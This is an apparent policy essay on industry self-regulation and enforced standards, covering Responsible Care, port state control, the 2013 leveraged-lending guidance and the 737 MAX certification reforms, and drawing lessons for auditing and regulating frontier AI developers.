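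It is harder to show that the institute caused the improvement. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early draft of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's work on the chemical industry, points out that when almost every company joins a programme at the same time, nobody is left to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the new regulations and stricter enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify faults in particular plants. Owners also had a commercial motive, because a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. The institute probably helped, but the figures cannot separate its contribution from the regulator's.

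### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In the late 1980s the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership.

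The programme had six codes containing more than a hundred management practices. The codes specified what kinds of staff and procedures companies should have, but not how much pollution they should eliminate. King and Lenox note that a company could satisfy the requirement to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a company for falling short.

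King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that manufacturers have to report. They gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They also compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry, because a large maker of synthetic fibres will usually emit more than a small maker of industrial gases, however careful it is.

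Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some comparisons they improved more slowly. A stricter analysis of whether the same company changed when it joined or left found no significant effect in either direction. Over the same period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so the programme could have looked like a success to anyone who saw only the members' falling emissions.

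King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance because it made careful and careless companies look alike. A careless company could join, point to the programme when critics complained and then relax. Lenox told a student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, that the industry had improved mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

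### A larger study, and a better result for accidents

The comparison could still be unfair if companies joined because they were finding it hard to cut pollution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addressed this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. It used reasons for joining that were unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, a company might join because of local pressure over a plant in New Jersey, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme although nothing had changed in Louisiana. If many such plants go on to pollute more than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is the likely cause. The method assumes that solving the problem in New Jersey doesn't make it cheaper to reduce pollution in Louisiana.

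They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with a similar plant outside the programme. Emissions across all the plants were falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

The same economists reached a very different conclusion about accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method, matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction.

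Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion is immediately visible and hurts the company that caused it, while a slow decline in emissions attracts little notice. They had also learned to fear their rivals' accidents. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company harmed its competitors more after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care existed. The programme protected the industry's reputation even though its members were not reducing pollution any faster, and that protection may have weakened their reason to do more.

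### Outside certification

In 2002, the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that accredited firms visit a company's headquarters and plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years.

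Two later studies tested the effect of certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after the rule came in. If members' emissions began to fall faster in 2005 but non-members' did too, the change could not be attributed to certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were.

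Certification could still have had a small effect that was hidden by yearly variation at individual plants. But the results are unsurprising, because the auditors certified management systems rather than pollution levels. A plant with high emissions could pass if it had a procedure for setting and reviewing its targets. The programme also had less left to add, because by 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988.

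Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation. The certification studies suggest that impartial checks achieve little alone, at least when auditors do not measure the harm itself.

### What AI developers have and lack

| | Gatekeeper | Shared blame for one company's failure | Number of companies | Regulator in reserve |
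|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film from 1934 | The studios' own theatres | Strong, because critics wanted to regulate the whole industry | A handful of major studios | State censors and the threat of federal censorship |
| Nuclear power | The insurer, in part | Strong after Three Mile Island | Dozens of utilities | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Chemicals | None | Strong after Bhopal, then weaker | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 belonged to the programme | Environmental agencies, with no role in enforcing the programme |
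| Frontier AI | None that covers all developers | Partial | Few at the frontier, more just behind it | The EU's AI Office, and mainly state attorneys general in the United States |

AI developers are closest to the film studios in number, but they have no equivalent of the studios' theatres for controlling distribution. A developer can offer a model on its own website or publish the weights. App stores, hosting sites and cloud companies could each refuse to deal with a careless developer, but a developer turned away by one can often go to another. If the leading developers agreed to shut out a rival, they could also face the antitrust problem that made the studios' fine impossible to collect. A government could reduce that risk by setting the standard itself or by giving the companies a legal exemption.

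AI developers only partly share the blame for one another's failures. California sued OpenAI alone over the attack on Hugging Face, while four non-profits sued five companies together over the danger their systems pose. A developer that expects the public to distinguish it from OpenAI has less reason to pay for a common programme. A worse accident could change that, as Three Mile Island did for the nuclear utilities. But the utilities faced little competition from one another and none from abroad. A strict programme among American AI developers would leave out the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models.

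The outside auditors promised under the 2026 White House Accord will resemble the chemical industry's certifiers, because they will assess a company's controls rather than the harm its models do. Unlike a film under Breen, a model can be released without their approval. Nuclear utilities that ignored their inspectors risked being reported to an agency that could close their plants. AI companies that ignore the auditors face no such risk, though in Europe the AI Office could serve as that agency.

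## Enforced floors in shipping, lending and aircraft certification

In shipping, corporate lending and aircraft certification, governments intervened to restore a standard that competition had lowered or was lowering, whereas the film, nuclear and chemical industries largely policed themselves. European ports have inspected foreign ships under a joint agreement for more than forty years, and several lax registries have improved. American guidance on risky loans restrained the largest banks, but some of the lending moved to firms it did not cover. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress tightened the approval of new aircraft designs, but serious faults remained in Boeing's factories.

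### Why ports began inspecting foreign ships

A merchant ship has to register with a country, called its flag state, which is responsible for making sure the ship is safe. Owners can usually choose the flag, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. A registry that checks little saves owners money on repairs and training, which puts owners who stay with a strict registry at a disadvantage.

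In March 1978, the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. Deutsche Flagge's *History • Mission* attributes the accident to a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate training and weak safety management. Western European countries were about to start enforcing rules on seafarers' working conditions. The public outcry over the spill led them to negotiate a broader agreement, according to the Paris MoU, the organisation that now runs it. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982. It now has 27 members, including Canada, although Russia's membership has been suspended since 2022.

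Inspectors board foreign ships in port and check them against international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions. They apply the same standards to a ship whose flag state never ratified a convention, so an owner can't escape a rule by choosing such a flag. If defects make the ship unseaworthy, the port detains it, which the European Union (2025) defines as formally prohibiting it from going to sea. The port doesn't have to win a court case to do this, and the owner loses income until the ship is fit to sail.

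Under rules summarised by the European Parliament, ports across the region can refuse entry for 3 months to a ship sailing under a poorly performing flag if inspectors have detained it more than twice in two or three years. A second ban lasts 12 months and a third at least 24. After that, another detention brings a permanent ban.

Ports compete for trade, so a country that inspected ships when its neighbours did not might have lost business to them. The joint agreement reduced that risk. Each member promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, and EU law made this compulsory for EU members in 1996. But in 1999 France inspected only 14 percent and Ireland 7.5 percent, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 1999*. Every member met the target by 2005.

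### Making a lax flag expensive

The Paris MoU began publishing a list of badly performing flags in 1992 and replaced it with black, grey and white lists in its 1999 report. The new lists use three years of inspections and compare each flag with a detention rate of 7 percent, allowing for chance. A flag with 1,000 inspections would have 70 detentions at that rate, but it goes on the black list only with about 84 or more, and on the white list with about 56 or fewer. With 100 inspections, the limits are about 12 and 2. The margin is proportionally wider for a small flag because a few unlucky inspections can change its rate a lot.

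The lists affect how often ports inspect a ship. Offshore Energy's *2008 Annual Report on Port State Control* describes a plan, due to take full effect in 2011, to inspect high-risk ships every six months and low-risk ships only every 24 to 36 months. A ship can count as low-risk only if its flag is on the white list. The owner of a well-kept ship therefore has a reason to leave a bad flag, and the registry has to improve to keep the fees. Before 1982, owners could save money by choosing a lax flag without facing consequences in port.

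Port records suggest that the lists reflect real differences between flags. In 2013, inspectors detained ships from black-listed flags in 13 percent of inspections, compared with 7.6 percent for grey-listed flags and 2.8 percent for white-listed ones, according to Marine Link.

### What happened to detentions

| Year | Detentions | Share of inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 525 | 3.7% |
| 1995 | 1,837 | 11.2% |
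| 2000 | 1,764 | 9.5% |
| 2005 | 994 | 4.7% |
| 2010 | 790 | 3.3% |
| 2019 | 536 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 688 | 4.2% |

Inspectors recorded more than twice as many defects on ships in 1995 as in 1991, with only 14 percent more inspections. Ships probably did not become that much more dangerous in four years, so inspectors had probably become stricter or better at choosing which ships to inspect. A rising detention rate can therefore be a sign that enforcement is working.

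The later fall is better evidence that the ships calling at these ports improved. From 2011, inspectors concentrated on high-risk ships, which should have pushed the detention rate up, but it was lower in 2019 than in 2010. But some of the worst ships went elsewhere. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2005* says that members had banned 96 ships in three years and that most were still operating in other regions, mainly the Black Sea. Its report for 2010 says some ships had probably left before the new inspection system began.

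Ship detentions have become more common since the pandemic. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) found no particular kind of defect behind the increase, but warned that it could mean shipping standards were falling. Members banned 19 ships in 2025, the most since before the pandemic.

### Whether the flags improved

The next table shows detentions as a share of inspections for five flags that were on the first black list.

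| Flag | 1997–1999 | 2023–2025 | List in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 21.9% | 3.8% | White |
| Malta | 11.1% | 2.8% | White |
| Cyprus | 10.8% | 3.0% | White |
| Panama | 10.4% | 5.9% | White |
| Belize | 31.4% | 13.5% | Black |
| All flags | 9.3% | 4.0% | |

Malta and Cyprus moved from the black list to the grey list in 2004 and to the white list in 2005. They had another incentive to improve, because they wanted to join the Paris MoU and first had to satisfy its monitoring teams. Both also joined the EU in 2004. These cases show that registries can improve when they want something from the countries that enforce the standard, but not that blacklisting alone would have been enough.

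Panama's position shows a weakness in the ranking. Its ships do worse than average but are still on the white list, because the yardstick has stayed at 7 percent while the average rate has more than halved. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027.

The worst ships also seem to have changed flags. Honduras had one of the highest detention rates in 1999, when inspectors examined 124 of its ships. In 2025 they carried out seven inspections of Honduran ships. The worst flags on the latest black list are Cameroon, Tanzania and Comoros, none of which was on any of the 1999 lists. *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?* (2011), which followed 7,500 ships over six years, found that ships in relatively poor condition were more likely to change flag. Ports can respond to this because they inspect the ship itself, whatever flag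 it flies.

Evidence about accidents is more limited. *Econometric analysis on the effectiveness across port state control regimes* (2007) used 183,819 inspections from several parts of the world and could measure an effect on very serious accidents, but not on lesser ones. TradeWinds reports a study in which more than 70 percent of ships involved in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had not been inspected in the same year. Inspectors deliberately leave low-risk ships alone for two years or more, so a missing inspection is not necessarily an oversight. But the researchers estimated that better predictions could nearly halve the number of risky ships that inspectors miss.

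### Checking the private inspectors

Many flag states leave detailed safety surveys to private companies called classification societies. The Paris MoU tracks how often these companies are responsible for serious defects in ships they approved. In 1999, it held them responsible for defects in 24 percent of detentions. The figure was 15 percent in 2019, according to its report for that year.

The latest report ranks each company. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors linked the American Bureau of Shipping to 5 detentions in 6,270 inspections, and the Bulgarian Register of Shipping to 11 in 273. Inspectors can still detain a ship whose owner hired a lenient surveyor, and the surveyor's failure becomes public.

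The auditors promised under the White House Accord face no equivalent check. An AI company will choose and pay its auditor, and the public will struggle to tell whether the auditor was too lenient. A government institute could retest a sample of audited models and publish the results for each auditor. This would cost much less than retesting every model, and it would give auditors a reason to maintain a good record.

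### What could serve as a port for AI

A port can enforce rules because a ship has to go there to deliver its cargo and can't leave without permission. A large market has some of the same power over an AI developer. Europe's power to withdraw a model from the market resembles a port ban, and a developer that wants European customers can't avoid it by moving its headquarters. This works only if the market is valuable enough that the developer would rather comply than leave.

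Cloud providers run the large data centres that most developers need to train a model and serve it to millions of people, and they can cut a developer off. They could require evidence of safety tests before granting access, much as a port checks a ship's certificates. But cloud providers compete for customers, as ports do, so a provider that imposed this condition alone could lose business. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so if they decided which rivals could use their data centres, those rivals could reasonably suspect them of protecting their own products.

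Developers can more easily avoid app stores and hosting sites, because they can use their own websites instead. Shipping has a similar gap. The Paris MoU's latest report warns of substandard ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without stopping at a port, and of ships using false flags and fraudulent certificates. Global Financial Integrity describes a US Federal Maritime Commission inquiry into such practices, including a "shadow fleet" involved in smuggling or illicit finance. A person who runs a downloaded model at home is even harder to reach, because the model doesn't have to pass through any place where others could check it.

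Port inspectors also had international conventions to enforce, which set standards for equipment such as lifeboats and fire doors. The Paris Memorandum provided a way to make ships comply. AI has no comparable set of technical standards. A cloud provider that wanted to enforce safety as ports do would first have to define a safe model, and a developer it turned away could dispute its definition.

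### The 2013 guidance on risky loans

Leveraged loans go to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. The bank that arranges one usually sells much of it to investors, so it earns a fee while others carry much of the risk. A bank that insists on safer terms may lose the business to a less cautious rival. In March 2013, the three federal bank regulators told banks in new guidance to tighten their standards. They also warned that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings, before interest, taxes and certain accounting charges, would raise concerns in most industries.

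Banks responded little at first. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators issued important clarifications. These came in an FAQ in November 2014, more than a year and a half after the guidance.

The delay matters for AI rules that use words such as "appropriate" and "significant". A bank could interpret the original guidance to suit its own business until examiners explained what they expected. The large banks also dealt with those examiners constantly, and the EU's small AI Office would find it hard to keep up that much contact with AI developers.

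Some of the lending then moved to non-banks, which did not have to follow the guidance. Kim and colleagues did not find that these lenders had laxer policies than banks. But the non-banks borrowed more from banks, possibly to finance the new loans. The banks may therefore have kept part of the risk while losing direct control over who received the money.

As an invented example, suppose banks make $100 billion of risky loans a year and the guidance makes them cut this to $70 billion. If non-banks make $20 billion of the loans that banks turned down, total risky lending falls by only $10 billion, a third of the banks' cut. If the non-banks borrow half of their $20 billion from banks, the banks' exposure falls by $20 billion instead of $30 billion. Of the banks' remaining exposure, $10 billion is now indirect and probably safer, because the non-banks take the first losses.

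The rule partly protected banks and their depositors but did less to reduce dangerous borrowing by companies, so whether it failed depends on which goal regulators had.

The guidance was also easy to undo. In 2017, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a rule and that regulators should have submitted it to Congress. The regulators then stressed that guidance did not have the force of law. In December 2025, two of the three agencies withdrew it, partly because they thought it had driven lending out of the banks.

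### What happens when an AI rule misses some developers

A rule that covers only the largest American developers could cause the same migration. If those developers refuse a category of dangerous requests, some users will turn to a foreign open-weight model that answers them. The rule would still make the American products safer, but total harm would fall by less than regulators would estimate from the companies' own figures. Regulators would need to measure what users did after a refusal, as Kim and colleagues did for borrowers.

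Migration is limited when the substitute is worse. A company can spend a loan from a non-bank as easily as one from a bank, but an open-weight model may lack the ability that made the leading model dangerous. In that case the rule prevents the harm until open models catch up. Even a delay of several months could be useful if software companies use it to fix flaws, which was the reasoning behind Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

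Just as the banks funded their new competitors, regulated companies may supply unregulated AI developers with computing power, investment or hosting. A government that can't regulate a foreign developer may still be able to regulate its suppliers. But this works only if the supplier knows who its customer is and what they are building, and a developer may find another supplier in a country with no such rule.

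AI is harder to regulate than lending in one respect. A non-bank that makes a bad loan loses some of its own money, which may be why Kim and colleagues did not find laxer policies at non-banks. A developer that releases open weights suffers little of the harm when a stranger misuses them, so it has less self-interested reason to be careful.

### How the 737 MAX's software escaped a full review

The lending guidance did not reach some competitors, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authority over every American airliner. But the FAA gradually passed more of the certification work to the manufacturers. It had long relied on their employees for some checks, because it could not hire enough engineers and the manufacturers knew their designs best. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, but under a system the agency created in 2005, Boeing came to select and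 manage them itself.

Competition gave Boeing more reason to move quickly. In December 2010, Airbus announced a version of its A320 airliner with more efficient engines. The next summer, American Airlines, an important Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Boeing dropped the idea of designing a new aircraft and put larger engines on the 737, which dated from the 1960s. It sold the 737 MAX partly on the promise that pilots of earlier 737s would not need simulator training. An investigation by the House Transportation Committee later revealed that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots did need that training.

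The new engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the surface by 2.5 degrees.

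The FAA never fully reviewed this more powerful version. Boeing did not send it an updated safety assessment, and the FAA staff responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that it now worked at low speed. Boeing's analysis also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

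A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a false sensor reading made the flight-control software, MCAS, push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

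China grounded the 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA acted on 13 March 2019, after most other major regulators. Foreign regulators had stopped relying on the regulator in the manufacturer's home country, much as ports had stopped relying on flag states. American airlines could not carry passengers on the aircraft again until the FAA lifted its order in November 2020, 20 months later.

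### What the 2020 law changed

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept the delegation system but gave the FAA more control over it.

| Weakness before the crashes | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| Boeing selected the employees who carried out checks for the FAA | The FAA must approve new appointments |
| Managers could put pressure on those employees | Companies can face civil penalties for interfering with their work |
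| FAA staff did not know how MCAS had changed | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to software that moves the flight controls |
| Boeing relied on optimistic assumptions about pilots | The FAA must review such assumptions before it delegates checks on critical features |
| The 737 lacked a modern system for ranking and explaining cockpit warnings | Airliners that the FAA approved after December 2022 had to have one |

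The duty to disclose changes is particularly relevant to AI, because developers also change their products after testing them.

Congress relaxed the last requirement almost as soon as it applied. Boeing had not obtained approval for two versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by the deadline. It argued that giving them different warning systems from the rest of the family could confuse pilots, and its chief executive said the company might cancel the MAX 10. In December 2022, Congress exempted both versions but required other safety improvements, including on aircraft already in service. Boeing's argument had some merit, but Congress had set the deadline for all manufacturers and then waived it for the company whose aircraft had led to the law.

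The FAA's reviews became harder to pass. Boeing had expected approval for the MAX 7 by 2022, but neither it nor the MAX 10 had been approved by the end of 2025. Part of the delay came from a problem with the engines' anti-icing system, which the FAA required Boeing to solve before it would approve the aircraft.

### The door plug and the limits on production

Minutes after an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 took off from Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out. All 177 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that four bolts were missing from the nearly new aircraft. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal or replaced the bolts. The board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that ineffective FAA oversight had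 contributed.

The factory had built the aircraft incorrectly from a sound design, so the accident does not show that the new rules on design approval failed. Congress had focused on design because the previous disaster began there. AI developers made a similar mistake when they strengthened the safeguards on released products while testing more dangerous models in poorly isolated systems.

The accident also cast doubt on how much Boeing's culture had changed. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress in the 2020 law reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety. Boeing had reorganised the unit that carried out checks for the FAA, which made retaliation against the unit's members harder but still possible.

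This time the FAA grounded the affected aircraft for about three weeks and capped Boeing's 737 MAX production at 38 a month until quality improved. Boeing could have paid a fine and kept rushing, but the cap removed much of the profit from rushing, and the FAA could easily check compliance by counting finished aircraft. The cap was still in place in October 2025, when the FAA raised it to 42.

In 2019, the FAA also took back the job of certifying that each new 737 MAX was safe to fly. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing issue some of those certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks.
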